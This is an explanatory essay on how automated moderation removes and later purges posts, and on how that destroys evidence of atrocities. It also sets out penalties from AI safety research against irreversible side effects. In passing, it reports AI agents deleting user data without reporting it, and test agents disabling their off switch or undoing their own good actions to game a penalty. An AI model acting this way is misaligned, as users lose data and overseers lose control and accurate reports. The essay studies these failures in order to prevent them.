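# Designing automated systems to preserve what they remove

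## What happens to a post when an automated system removes it

Content moderation is how an online platform decides what its users may publish and removes what breaks its rules. On the largest platforms, software now makes most of those decisions. Much of what it removes is spam or fraud not worth keeping, but some of it records real events. Syrian activists relied mainly on social media to publish film of protests and shelling, according to a 2019 paper by Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and two partner organisations. When a platform removes a video like that, prosecutors and historians may lose the only copy they could have obtained.

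When a video breaks a platform's rules, the rules call only for hiding it. The platform usually deletes it permanently later, when a timer runs out, and often nobody has decided that it should. Anyone who builds or judges an automated removal system has to ask how to hide videos without causing their later deletion.

### Removal, soft deletion, purge and destruction

Removal means hiding a post from some or all users, whether or not a copy survives. Age limits and worldwide blocks are both removals in this sense. Systems commonly remove a post by soft deletion, which marks it as deleted and stops showing it but leaves the stored file in place. A purge later wipes that file, and the time between the soft deletion and the purge is the retention period. Destruction is the loss of every copy that anyone could restore, so a purge on one platform destroys a post only if neither the uploader nor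 anyone else has a copy.

These distinctions matter because moderation systems make mistakes, sometimes many at once. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug caused wrongful removals on Facebook and Instagram to more than double for a very brief period in late 2025. While the affected posts are only soft-deleted, engineers can reverse such an error by changing the marks back. After a purge, the company can admit the error and lift the penalty on the account, but it cannot restore the posts.

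### One video, from upload to purge

Suppose a bystander films the minutes after an airstrike and uploads the clip to a large video platform. Automated checks begin before anyone can watch it. YouTube's systems start scanning as soon as a user tries to publish, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general, describes the same order.

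An early check compares the clip with lists of files that reviewers have already judged. To make the comparison fast, the platform computes a hash, a short string of characters that identifies the file. A cryptographic hash changes if any bit of the file changes, so it catches only exact copies. Platforms add looser similarity detectors to catch trimmed or re-encoded versions.

Companies also pool such lists. The best known belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), founded by Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube, which agreed in 2016 to build a shared database. When a member identifies an item as terrorist content under its own policies, it can add the item's hash, and other members can then block matching uploads. The database held over 300,000 unique hashes in July 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable*. One of its categories is "Graphic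 Violence Against Defenseless People", which can easily cover footage of a war crime.

Members enter only a video's fingerprint, or hash, in the database, and nobody can turn it back into the video, so the database is useless as an archive. If the company that first flagged the airstrike clip later deletes its copy, the hash remains and continues to block uploads of surviving copies. Al Jaloud and colleagues objected that a shared database spreads one company's error across the internet. Members may still decide each case for themselves, but Human Rights Watch thought small companies would probably remove every match because they lack the staff to review each one.

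If the clip matches, the upload fails, which is the first point where a copy can disappear. Google does not state in its FAQ what happens to a rejected file.

A clip without a match goes to a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely an item is to break a rule. The company sets thresholds for the resulting score. In an invented example, the system might automatically remove anything above 0.95, send anything between 0.60 and 0.95 to a person, and publish the rest. TikTok describes a similar system without giving its figures, and says it uses automatic removal where violations are most clear-cut, such as nudity. Lowering the upper threshold to 0.90 would catch more propaganda, but also more of the news footage that resembles it. An airstrike clip and a militant group's recruitment film may show the same rubble and weapons, and differ mostly in who filmed them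 and why. EFF noted that in April 2022 Facebook temporarily blocked hashtags people were using to document the killing of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha. Meta, Facebook's owner, attributed this to automatic scanning for violent content.

Google says its human reviewers protect content with an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purpose, and that flagged items generally go to them unless the company is highly certain of a violation. When software removes a clip by itself, those reviewers never see it. Meta is shifting more of its review to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced a transition over several years that would reduce human review where automation is easy and keep people for the most sensitive areas. By June, MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reported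 that the company was speeding up the transition. The newer models may well judge context better than older classifiers did, and Meta's early tests showed fewer mistakes. That would reduce the number of wrong removals, but it wouldn't change what happens to the file after each one.

If a reviewer finds the clip too graphic for a general audience, YouTube can limit it to signed-in adults or put it behind a warning instead of removing it. Neither measure puts the stored copy at risk. If the reviewer removes the clip, YouTube sends the uploader a notice with the reason and, in most cases, a link to appeal.

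The clip can also disappear without anyone having judged it. YouTube terminates a channel after three strikes in 90 days or one severe violation, and removes all the channel's videos with it. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* reports that in one quarter, no later than early 2025, the company removed 9.5 million videos individually and another 54.2 million through channel terminations. Spam accounted for 87 percent of the terminated channels, but the company also closed about 47,000 for promoting violence or violent extremism. A channel that documents a war is at some risk of being closed by mistake on those grounds.

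Al Jaloud and colleagues observed that restoration is nearly impossible when the uploader cannot appeal because they are dead, under arrest or without access to email, all of which are common in war. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that people whose accounts Meta had deleted in error often could appeal only to more AI. According to Human Rights Watch, users appealed fewer than 2 percent of Facebook's 25.5 million removals for graphic violence in the first three months of 2020, and the company restored a quarter of the items they appealed. For "terrorist propaganda" it restored 22,900 items on appeal and 199,200 without an appeal. It could restore them only because it still had the files.

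Then the retention period ends and the purge runs. How much it destroys depends on how far the clip had travelled:

- **Blocked at upload.** The public never had access and the platform may never have kept the file. The bystander's phone could hold the only copy.
- **Removed before anyone saw it.** The platform has a stored copy until the purge, but no outsider knows that there is anything to ask for.
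- **Removed after people saw it.** A viewer may have saved the clip or cited it, and even a dead link shows an investigator that something was there.

Human Rights Watch concluded that no one can know how much potential evidence disappears before anyone sees it. Attempts to count the losses depend on links and copies collected beforehand, so they mostly measure material that people had already seen.

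### How much platforms remove, and how much of it by machine

TikTok removed about 188.3 million videos worldwide between April and June 2026, or 0.4 percent of the 42.2 billion published, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Automated systems made 97.4 percent of the removals, the highest share the company has recorded, and 92.7 percent of the removed videos came down within a day of posting. TikTok reinstated around 6.3 million videos after appeals in the same period, about one for every thirty it removed. In the European Union, its systems acted on 93.8 percent of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, according to the trade publication Global Dating Insights.

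YouTube removes fewer videos than TikTok, and Google's *Transparency Center* reports more than 20.7 million removals for the second half of 2025. In the older quarterly breakdown, automated systems were the first to flag 96.5 percent of the videos removed individually. That figure is not equivalent to TikTok's, because on YouTube a person often decides whether to remove a video after an automated system flags it.

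In the third quarter of 2025, Meta removed less than 1 percent of the "hundreds of billions" of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram, and it removed less than 0.1 percent of all items in error. With a total that large, this could still mean hundreds of millions of wrong removals in the quarter. Meta also publishes its "enforcement precision," the share of removals that were correct. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram by the end of June 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. TikTok's reinstatement figure looks better, but it counts only errors that users contested successfully.

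The share of posts removed before anyone sees them has also grown. In early 2020, 49.9 percent of the videos YouTube removed had no views. In the later quarterly breakdown, 54.9 percent had none and another quarter had ten or fewer. TikTok says that over 96 percent of its automated removals in 2024 came before the first view. For most purposes this is a success. The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026) reports that Meta acted on 33.2 million items of child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, and there is no case for letting users see such material before it is removed. But if the airstrike clip is removed this quickly, the platform may hold the only copy outside the bystander's phone.

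### What platforms disclose about keeping removed material

Platforms disclose very little about how long they keep removed content. The most direct answers date from 2020, when Human Rights Watch wrote to Facebook, Twitter and Google. A Facebook representative replied that the law allowed the company to keep removed content only for a limited time, that the limit varied with the type of abuse, and that law enforcement could request an extension. Twitter said that it kept different types of information for different lengths of time. Google had not replied when Human Rights Watch published its report.

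Platforms sometimes kept removed content longer than their stated limits. Facebook said it preserved content for 90 days after removal if it received a valid request, but Human Rights Watch knew of material the company had held for much longer, and of at least one video that YouTube restored after two years. Investigators cannot rely on this, because nobody outside the company can tell which items it still has. Statutes set minimum retention periods for some categories of content, but not for everything a platform removes.

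A preservation request works as a legal hold, which is an order or decision that suspends purging for specified material. Someone has to specify the material, which nobody can do for a clip that no outsider saw.

### Why the loss does not show up in the score

A side effect is a change that a system causes but that its task did not require and its objective did not count. A moderator's task is to get harmful items out of view, and the published measures reflect that task. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives three measures for violent and graphic content, which are prevalence (how common violations are), content actioned, and the proactive rate (the share of violations that the company found before a user reported them). Meta's *Content actioned* (2024) defines content actioned as the number of posts and accounts that the company removed, covered with a warning or disabled.

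Removing the airstrike clip adds one to the count of content actioned. If no user had complained about it yet, the proactive rate also goes up a little, and prevalence may go down. When the purge later deletes the file, none of these numbers changes.

Enforcement precision comes closer because it counts wrongful removals. But it gives the same weight to a mistake the company reversed within an hour as to one it can never reverse. It also counts a removal as correct whenever the post broke the rules. Film of an execution can break a rule on graphic violence and still be the best evidence of the crime, so a system with perfect precision could destroy a great deal of evidence. Researchers have proposed formal measures that penalize a system for irreversible changes. A platform can start without one, because the purge is a separate step from the classifier's decision and engineers can change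 it without retraining anything.

Like automated moderators, AI agents can delete things. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or editing files. When a user asks an agent to free up disk space or repair a failing program, the agent may succeed but delete data the user still wanted. A test that checks only for free space or a working program will still pass. Agents often skip the stage in which deleted data can still be recovered. A delete command in a terminal normally bypasses the recycle bin, and writing new contents over a file leaves no earlier version unless something saved one first. The agent may also not report what it deleted, so the user may discover the loss only when they look for the file.

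## What evidence of atrocities has been lost, and how the losses are counted

Platforms publish how many posts they remove, but not how many files they later permanently delete, so outside researchers mostly have to count links that no longer work. The largest of these counts date from 2020, three years after YouTube closed hundreds of Syrian channels.

### YouTube's removals of 2017

In August 2017 YouTube said it was using machine learning to find and remove terrorist and violent extremist videos. Almost overnight it closed the channels of 900 groups and individuals documenting the Syrian war, according to The Intercept's *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities*, published that November. One channel belonged to Bellingcat, a British-based group that investigates conflicts using material posted online. Another belonged to the Idlib Media Center, one of the few groups still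 producing video from the last rebel-held province. A manager there said the center had lost three years of documentation. YouTube also took down material from Airwars, which monitors civilian deaths from airstrikes.

YouTube's stated policy until March 2020 was to have people review anything its software flagged as extremist before removing it. If YouTube followed that policy in 2017, its reviewers approved the removal of even Bellingcat's material.

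It is hard to establish how much of this material was restored. Human Rights Watch reported in 2020 that Mnemonic, a Berlin nonprofit that archives footage of human rights violations, had helped get 650,357 items reinstated, including film of chemical weapons attacks and attacks on hospitals. That total covers several companies and years and doesn't separate the Syrian channels of 2017 from later cases.

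### Checking whether saved links still work

Mnemonic can count removals because it saves posts before they disappear. Its Syrian Archive project selects accounts that publish human rights material and copies their posts to its own servers. A script checks every month whether each original is still online. The Yemeni Archive, a sister project, also keeps its own copies.

Between January 2007 and February 2020, Human Rights Watch linked to 5,396 items on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to support allegations of abuse. In April 2020, its staff tried all the links again.

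| What was checked | Date | Items | Offline | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | June 2020 | 1,748,358 | 361,061 | 20.7% |
| Syrian Archive, tweets | June 2020 | 1,039,566 | 121,178 | 11.7% |
| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos | June 2020 | 444,199 | 61,236 | 13.8% |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets | June 2020 | 192,998 | 15,860 | 8.2% |
| Links cited by Human Rights Watch | April 2020 | 5,396 | 619 | 11.5% |

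Mnemonic has a copy of everything in the first four rows, so none of those 559,335 missing items counts as destroyed. They help estimate what probably happened to similar videos that nobody saved. The last row is a much smaller sample, but a researcher had already judged each item good enough to support a published allegation. Some of those 619 items may be permanently lost, because Human Rights Watch had not saved everything it linked to. When it asked the companies for copies of the missing items, Twitter refused and the others did not supply them.

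A dead link doesn't reveal who removed the post. Uploaders also delete videos or make them private, sometimes because they or the people in them are in danger. The Human Rights Watch report describes the 619 items as removed in its methodology, but states in a later chapter that the error messages generally gave no clear reason. One read only "Video unavailable". Christoph Koettl of Amnesty International had the same problem with a video that, according to his source, showed an unlawful killing in Nigeria. The video was gone by the time he clicked on the link, and YouTube told him it could not restore it. A spokesperson told The Intercept that in such a case the company has to respect the wishes of the person who posted the video.

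The five percentages are also hard to compare, because older links have had more time to disappear. If 4 percent of a collection disappears each year, about 4 percent will be missing after one year and more than 18 percent after five. So the Syrian videos may have disappeared more often than the Yemeni ones because YouTube treated them more harshly, or partly because they had been online longer. A fair comparison would need the date of each post and the date it went offline. Mnemonic's monthly checks could supply the second date to within a few weeks.

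Counts of offline videos also leave out those that were removed and later restored. A monthly check records whether a video is online that day, so a video that YouTube removed in 2017 and restored in 2018 counts as online in 2020. Mnemonic helped restore 650,357 items, more than the total it found offline in June 2020. Even if some of those items were never in its archives, platforms must at some point have removed far more than the table shows.

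The archives also miss whatever disappeared before anyone could copy it. A video that stayed online for three hours is much less likely to be in the Syrian Archive than one that stayed up for three years, so the quickest removals are underrepresented. Facebook is missing from the archives' figures. Syrian Archive could not test for removals there because the company restricted outside researchers' access to the interface that scripts use to run such tests. Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, told The Intercept that Facebook had erased 80 percent of the firsthand reports posted there about the 2013 chemical attack on Damascus. Facebook declined to answer a question about his estimate, and the article does not explain how he reached it.

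### Did the rate of removal double in 2020?

In March 2020, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter sent office staff home because of COVID-19 and warned that software would make more of their moderation decisions, with more mistakes. That June, a Taipei Times article quoted Jeff Deutch, a researcher at Syrian Archive, as saying that the removal rate for Syrian human rights videos on YouTube had "roughly doubled" since the start of the year, from 13 percent to 20 percent.

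Going from 13 to 20 is an increase of about 54 percent, well short of double. The article also reports that more than 350,000 videos had disappeared by May 2020, up about 75 percent from 200,000 a year earlier.

The 20 percent figure looks like a running total instead of a rate, since 350,000 is almost exactly 20 percent of the 1.75 million videos in the archive. A running total rises slowly even when new removals speed up a lot. If the archive held about 1.75 million videos the whole time, around 120,000 of them went offline between January and May 2020, compared with about 30,000 in the seven or eight months before that. This calculation is rough because the archive may well have grown in the meantime, but it suggests that removals accelerated by considerably more than a factor of two, and that Deutch's percentages were the wrong way to measure the acceleration.

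The timing also suggests that automated removal contributed to the losses. YouTube had just announced that its software would remove some videos without human review, and uploaders had no obvious reason to start deleting their own videos much faster that spring.

### Uploading footage to see what happens

None of these counts can include videos that platforms block during upload. A European police officer who investigates war crimes told Human Rights Watch that he could be unable to pursue a case if a post disappears without a trace.

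One way around this is to upload footage and see what the platform does with it. For the BBC's *AI* (2023), an article on the loss of war crimes evidence, reporters did this with four videos by Ihor Zakharenko, a former travel journalist. He had filmed the bodies of at least 17 people in a suburb of Kyiv where Russian troops had shot civilians trying to flee. He wanted to answer Russian statements that such scenes were fake, but Facebook and Instagram had quickly removed his posts.

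The reporters uploaded the four videos to Instagram and YouTube from dummy accounts. Instagram removed three of them within a minute. YouTube restricted the same three to adults, then removed them ten minutes later. When the reporters tried again, the uploads failed completely. They appealed, saying the videos contained evidence of war crimes, but the appeal was rejected.

Unlike a dead link, the test showed the reporters that the uploader had not deleted the videos, how long each one stayed online, and that the later attempt failed. Both companies exempt graphic war footage that is in the public interest, but those exemptions did not protect these videos, even after an appeal. YouTube replied that it is not an archive and that people who document abuses should preserve their own material.

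Four videos by one person are far too few to estimate how often this happens. A platform may also treat a dummy account, which has no history or audience, with more suspicion than an established news channel. A larger version of the test would use many clips, several kinds of account and some harmless videos for comparison. Only a platform could draw a sample from everything it has removed.

### What successful appeals show

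A successful appeal is better evidence of error than a dead link, because the company has admitted the mistake. But appeals succeed much more often under some rules than others.

In early 2020 Facebook restored about a quarter of the items that users appealed under each of its rules on organised hate and graphic violence, according to figures that Human Rights Watch reported. The share was about 13 percent for "terrorist propaganda" and about 5 percent for hate speech. These percentages can't be applied to all removals, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they can win. But many people with a good case never appeal, and most of Facebook's restorations in the terrorism category came without an appeal.

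Baraa Razzouk, a student journalist in the Syrian city of Idlib, did not appeal when YouTube deleted more than a dozen of his videos of protests and attacks in June 2020. YouTube restored 17 after the Thomson Reuters Foundation asked about his account, according to the Taipei Times. Yahya Daoud, a Syrian rescue worker, tried to appeal when Facebook deleted the account he had used since 2011, but failed. He had relied on the account as his archive of the war, including the deaths of his friends and his mother.

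*The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025* (Cristiano, 2026) gives more recent figures for Palestinian content. It analysed 3,520 cases that Facebook and Instagram users had reported to 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group. Meta reversed its decision in 926 of them, or 26 percent, after 7amleh took them up, usually without clearly explaining why. Meta had applied its rules on dangerous organisations to media outlets in 102 cases and later restored 28.

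The 26 percent comes from cases in which users believed that Meta had wronged them, so it is not an error rate for Palestinian posts in general, as Cristiano warns. Only a quarter of the cases concerned the removal of a particular post. A third were account suspensions, and most of the rest were restrictions such as a ban on live broadcasting. According to the report, restorations rose from 17 cases to 330 after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Those two numbers add up to far fewer than 926, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

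### Gaza, Sudan, Ukraine and Iran

There is plenty of evidence that platforms have removed footage of the wars since 2022, but most of the published figures don't measure how much evidence was lost. Early in the invasion of Ukraine, the BBC's *Are tech companies removing evidence of war crimes?* reported that researchers could not work out how much Ukrainian footage the platforms were taking down. Sam Gregory of Witness, a group that helps people film abuses, complained that none of the companies was very transparent.

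Writing about Gaza in *The Hidden Risks of Platform Control Over Historical Memory*, Gribanova (2025) said that platforms had removed millions of records of violent events, but did not explain how they were counted. The specific figures she cites are much smaller. Human Rights Watch recorded 1,050 removals and other restrictions on Facebook and Instagram during the first month of the war, and Sada Social documented more than 25,000 "digital violations" against Palestinian content in 2024. Both totals depend on what people noticed and reported, and cover political opinion as well as footage. Human Rights Watch also found that Meta relied heavily on automated tools to remove Palestinian content, and that more than 300 users had been unable to appeal a restriction on their account.

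By September 2026, a site called ArchiveGenocide had collected more than 150,000 videos and photographs from Gaza, according to Ethnos' *Ενάντια στη λήθη* (2026), a report in the Greek press. That figure doesn't count losses, but if the site has recorded where each item came from, someone could eventually produce a better count by checking the original links, as Mnemonic did for Syria.

In early October 2025 YouTube closed the channels of three human rights groups, Al-Haq, Al Mezan and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, causing the largest documented single loss of Palestinian footage. No classifier was involved. The United States had sanctioned all three groups a month earlier for working with the International Criminal Court (ICC), which prosecutes individuals for war crimes and had charged Israeli leaders. The Intercept (2025) counted more than 700 lost videos, including testimony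 from people who said Israeli forces had tortured them and an analysis of the killing of the journalist Shireen Abu Akleh. Some survive on the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine or on other platforms, but many do not seem to be available elsewhere online, and no complete list of the channels' contents exists.

Google confirmed that it had closed the channels because of the sanctions, but YouTube told Al-Haq that its content violated the platform's guidelines. Anyone who classified removals by the notices users receive would have wrongly grouped this one with ordinary moderation errors. Because the channels were closed over sanctions, a more accurate classifier would not have saved any of these videos, but a rule that delays permanent deletion after any removal might have.

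The sanctions were still in place in October 2026, according to Front Line Defenders' *OPT/Israel* (2026). In late November, Hurowitz reported in *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine* (2026) that a US judge had found that the ICC sanctions violated the First Amendment, and that the decision protects all Americans, not only the plaintiffs. Even if the ruling makes it possible for the channels to return, Google can restore the videos only if it has kept them.

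Governments also ask platforms directly to remove posts. Biddle (2026), in *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show*, found that Israel had asked Meta to take down posts about its war with Iran. Most of his examples expressed support for Iran or mourned its leader, but some showed the impacts of Iranian missiles, footage that an investigator might need. Meta complied in some cases and did not answer when Biddle asked how many. In some requests, Israel cited only Meta's rules and did not allege that the posts broke Israeli law. Meta says it judges every reported post by its policies no matter who reported it, so these removals may look like routine enforcement in its statistics.

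In Sudan, fighters have published much of the footage themselves. After the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, took the city of El Fasher in October 2025, its soldiers posted videos on TikTok and Facebook. Lighthouse Reports' *The Killing Fields of El Fasher* describes how reporters collected and saved dozens of them from a single week. Dabanga's *Sudan's 'lion cubs'* gives an example of how such material can disappear. Bellingcat was investigating a boy who appeared in the group's videos and had his own TikTok account, where one post had more than 1.6 million views. TikTok closed the account after Bellingcat asked about it. Although there are good reasons to take down a child soldier's account, the videos may also help identify the adults who recruited him, so an investigator has to save everything before contacting the platform.

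### What a single file can do in a case

In January 2014 a Syrian media activist named Abdulsalam photographed the victims of a barrel bomb that had hit a bakery in al-Bab. He put the pictures on Facebook within hours, partly because he feared losing his camera or computer. Seven months later Facebook removed them after other users complained that they were too gory. By then the Islamic State had burned his office and the hard drive in it, and he had no other copies. Ole Solvang of Human Rights Watch, who had been investigating a pattern of helicopter attacks on bakeries in the same province, never saw the photographs. Solvang told The Intercept that such material could become important evidence if there was ever a trial.

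In the case of Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, investigators were able to save videos while they were still online because they were following events as they happened. That is unusual at the ICC, which often begins investigating years after a crime, when platforms have had plenty of time to remove and purge the footage. The court issued warrants for his arrest in August 2017 and July 2018 for killings in and around Benghazi, relying largely on seven videos posted on social media, some by his own unit. Human Rights Watch described this as the first time such videos had played a key role in starting an ICC investigation into a particular series of crimes. The first warrant came in the same month as YouTube's announcement about machine learning. When Syrian Archive asked YouTube to restore some of the videos it had just removed, the officials it spoke to did not seem to know about the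 warrant.

In July 2019, Nick Waters of Bellingcat was investigating a June 2015 airstrike in Sabr Valley, Yemen, that had killed at least 55 civilians, according to Amnesty International. He found a high-definition video on YouTube that was much clearer than any he had seen. It showed the bomb falling, children it had killed, and enough of the landscape to establish the location. The video had been online for several years, but Waters sent the link to a colleague, who watched it, and by the next day it was gone. He wondered whether their viewing had triggered the algorithm, but YouTube would not explain the removal, and he could not get a copy from the company. In 2020 he learned that the Yemeni Archive had saved one.

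In another case, the people who posted the video took it down themselves. In September 2015 the US-led coalition against the Islamic State published film of an airstrike near Mosul in Iraq, with a caption saying the strike had destroyed a car bomb factory. Bassim Razzo watched it and recognised his own home and his brother's. The strike had killed four members of his family. Journalists working for the *New York Times Magazine* saved the video before the coalition removed it in November 2016, after one of them had contacted the coalition about the strike. The film became a key part of their investigation of more than 100 airstrikes, which found that the coalition was killing civilians at a much higher rate than it admitted. The coalition eventually offered Razzo compensation, which he refused as far too small.

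A policy that preserves only what moderators remove would not have covered the Razzo video, because the uploader deleted it. Organizations other than human rights groups also need such copies. Airwars saved some Islamic State videos before the platforms removed them, and the coalition once asked Airwars for a deleted video that showed civilian harm from one of the coalition's own strikes.

Even when another copy exists, finding it takes time. Bellingcat used online photographs and videos to connect a Russian missile launcher with the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. When lawyers later asked for this material, Bellingcat found that much of it had gone offline, and its staff had to search for substitutes.

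A Swedish prosecution shows most clearly what a platform's own stored data can add. Haisam Omar Sakhanh, a former Syrian rebel, appeared in a video of fighters shooting captured soldiers in 2012. The *New York Times* had published the video, so the killings were not in doubt, but Sakhanh said in his defence that the men had first been sentenced to death after a long trial. The prosecutor, Henrik Attorps, found YouTube videos of Sakhanh in the battle where the soldiers were captured, and obtained the exact posting times from the company. He also obtained data from Facebook about an account belonging to Sakhanh's group, which no longer existed. Facebook still had the account's announcements of the attack and the time of each one. Together, the data showed that the shootings took place no more than 48 hours after the announcement, too soon for a long trial to have been held. In 2017 the court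 sentenced Sakhanh to life in prison.

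## Putting a cost on a deletion that cannot be undone

Because platforms' published measures do not count purged files, an automated system will avoid destroying evidence only if its designers penalize destruction. Researchers have worked on this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For example, they wanted a robot carrying a box across a room to avoid breaking a vase in its path, without having to list every object it should leave alone. Economists had published a related result in 1974.

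Both approaches apply to a moderator handling a video that breaks the rules. The moderator can hide the video and keep a copy, or destroy it. Either choice removes the video from view, so if the reward depends only on that, both choices score the same.

### Counting the states that become unreachable

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty based on what an agent can still bring about after it acts. A state is reachable to degree 1 if the agent is already in it. Each step needed to get there multiplies that figure by a discount factor slightly below 1, and a state with no route to it scores 0. The penalty compares the current state with a baseline state:

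penalty = (1/N) × the sum, over all N states x, of max(R(baseline, x) − R(current, x), 0)

Here R(a, x) is how reachable x is from a. The penalty is therefore the average loss of reachability, and gains count as zero.

Suppose the video can be visible, hidden or destroyed. Each state is one step from the others, except that nothing leads back from destroyed. With a discount of 0.99, the reachabilities are:

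| From | To visible | To hidden | To destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hidden | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Destroyed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The baseline is the visible video. Hiding it lowers the reachability of "visible" from 1 to 0.99 and changes nothing else, so the penalty is 0.01 ÷ 3, or about 0.003. Destroying it lowers the reachability of "visible" from 1 to 0 and of "hidden" from 0.99 to 0, so the penalty is 1.99 ÷ 3, or about 0.66, which is roughly 200 times the penalty for hiding it.

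The designer multiplies the penalty by a weight, β, and subtracts the result from the reward. If keeping a copy did not reduce the reward, any positive β would make hiding the better choice. If it reduces the reward by c, the system will still keep the copy as long as c is less than 0.66β, so β determines how much reward the system will give up to avoid destroying something.

### Choosing the baseline

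Videos also disappear for reasons unrelated to the moderator, as when an uploader deletes one. A system that compares everything with the starting state would count this as a loss and have an incentive to prevent it. Krakovna and colleagues reproduced the problem in a simulated sushi restaurant, where some agents took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

One alternative is to compare the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The agent is then not penalized for the uploader's own deletion, because it would have happened anyway. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes this comparison as the usual approach, and notes that the do-nothing case is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of good performance. In moderation, doing nothing would leave abuse online.

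The do-nothing baseline can also give a system a reason to undo its own rescue. Suppose a system earns a reward for rescuing a file from a scheduled purge. If it had done nothing, the file would be gone. The rescued file is one step away from that state, so it adds a penalty of about 0.003 at every step. The system can avoid the penalty by collecting its reward and then letting the purge delete the file. In tests, agents did the equivalent with a vase. They took it off a conveyor belt to earn the reward, then put it back on the belt, where it would break.

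*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids this by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment. On its own, this comparison fails badly with purge timers. Hiding a video starts the timer, and by the last day the file will be destroyed even if the agent does nothing, so the purge adds no penalty. Designers can partly fix this by simulating the future whenever the agent acts and adding the predicted loss to the penalty immediately.

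Under the formula that Krakovna and colleagues give for such delayed effects, the cost of hiding the video depends heavily on the timer. Suppose each step is a day, the same discount factor of 0.99 applies to future days, and the platform purges hidden files after 30 days. Hiding the video then costs 0.49 instead of 0.003, not far below the cost of destroying it immediately. With a one-year timer, the cost falls to 0.017. This is misleadingly low, because at 0.99 a day, a loss one year away counts for only about a fortieth of a loss today. War crimes investigators often start years after the event, so a designer who wants to protect evidence needs a discount factor much closer to 1.

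Adding the loss in advance also removes the incentive to prevent it later. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent leaving a house. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty when it opens the door, so it gains nothing by closing it afterwards. Similarly, a moderation system that took the full penalty on the day it hid a video would gain nothing by cancelling the purge later. The paper recommends returning to the comparison with having done nothing from the start, which keeps the incentive to cancel. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) treats the choice of baseline as unsolved, because each existing baseline gives the wrong incentive in some cases. For purge timers, the 2020 recommendation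 seems right, since the system itself set in motion the loss it needs to prevent.

### Counting goals and future tasks instead of states

Relative reachability gives every state the same importance. Turner and colleagues instead measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, an approach they call attainable utility preservation. For each goal, they compare the best total reward the agent could get after the action with the best it could get after doing nothing. They add up the absolute differences and divide by the total available after doing nothing.

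Suitable goals for the moderator might be restoring the video after an appeal, giving a copy to an investigator, and keeping the video out of public view. Suppose a goal is worth 1 when achieved and 0.99 when it is one step away. If the moderator does nothing, the three goals are worth 1, 0.99 and 0.99. If it hides the video, they are worth 0.99, 0.99 and 1, which gives a penalty of about 0.007. If it destroys the video, they are worth 0, 0 and 1, which gives a penalty of about 0.67.

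This penalty also counts gains, for a reason unrelated to moderation. An agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. In five small tests, attainable utility preservation produced the best outcome every time, while relative reachability failed two. In one the agent disabled the off switch, and in the other it put the vase back on the belt. But penalising gains would also discourage a system from making a second copy of evidence with a full record of its origin, because that copy makes later uses easier. A system meant to preserve evidence should probably count only losses, and its designers should protect the off switch in some other way.

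In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent an extra reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks. If the three states of the video are three equally likely tasks, the average score is 0.993 while the video is visible or hidden and 0.333 once it is destroyed. This version again gives the agent a reason to stop uploaders from deleting their videos. They therefore gave credit for a task only to the extent that it would also have been achievable if the agent had done nothing. The scores for the visible, hidden and destroyed states become 0.993, 0.990 and 0.330, so hiding the video lowers the score by 0.003 and destroying it lowers the score by 0.66, the same as under relative reachability. They proved that the two methods always create the same incentives when each action has only one possible outcome.

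Thinking in tasks is practical for someone building a moderation system because an appeals team or a war crimes unit can estimate how often it will need a removed video, whereas few people could say how much a "state" matters.

### Spam and evidence get the same penalty

Every figure so far would be the same for the airstrike clip as for an advertisement for counterfeit handbags. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this objection with a chemical plant whose controller receives a penalty for each kilogram of waste. The penalty is the same for oxygen and poison, so the controller may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one allows the toxic waste. A platform that applied the same penalty to every deletion would similarly have to keep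 all of its spam or risk losing evidence.

Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that designers could give each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. Designers can also choose the goals used in attainable utility preservation, or the future tasks treated as likely. Any of these methods can separate evidence from spam, but only once someone has said which videos matter. Lindner and colleagues regard deciding what matters as an open problem for agents in general. It is easier for a platform, which has only one kind of object to judge and already has staff who do so.

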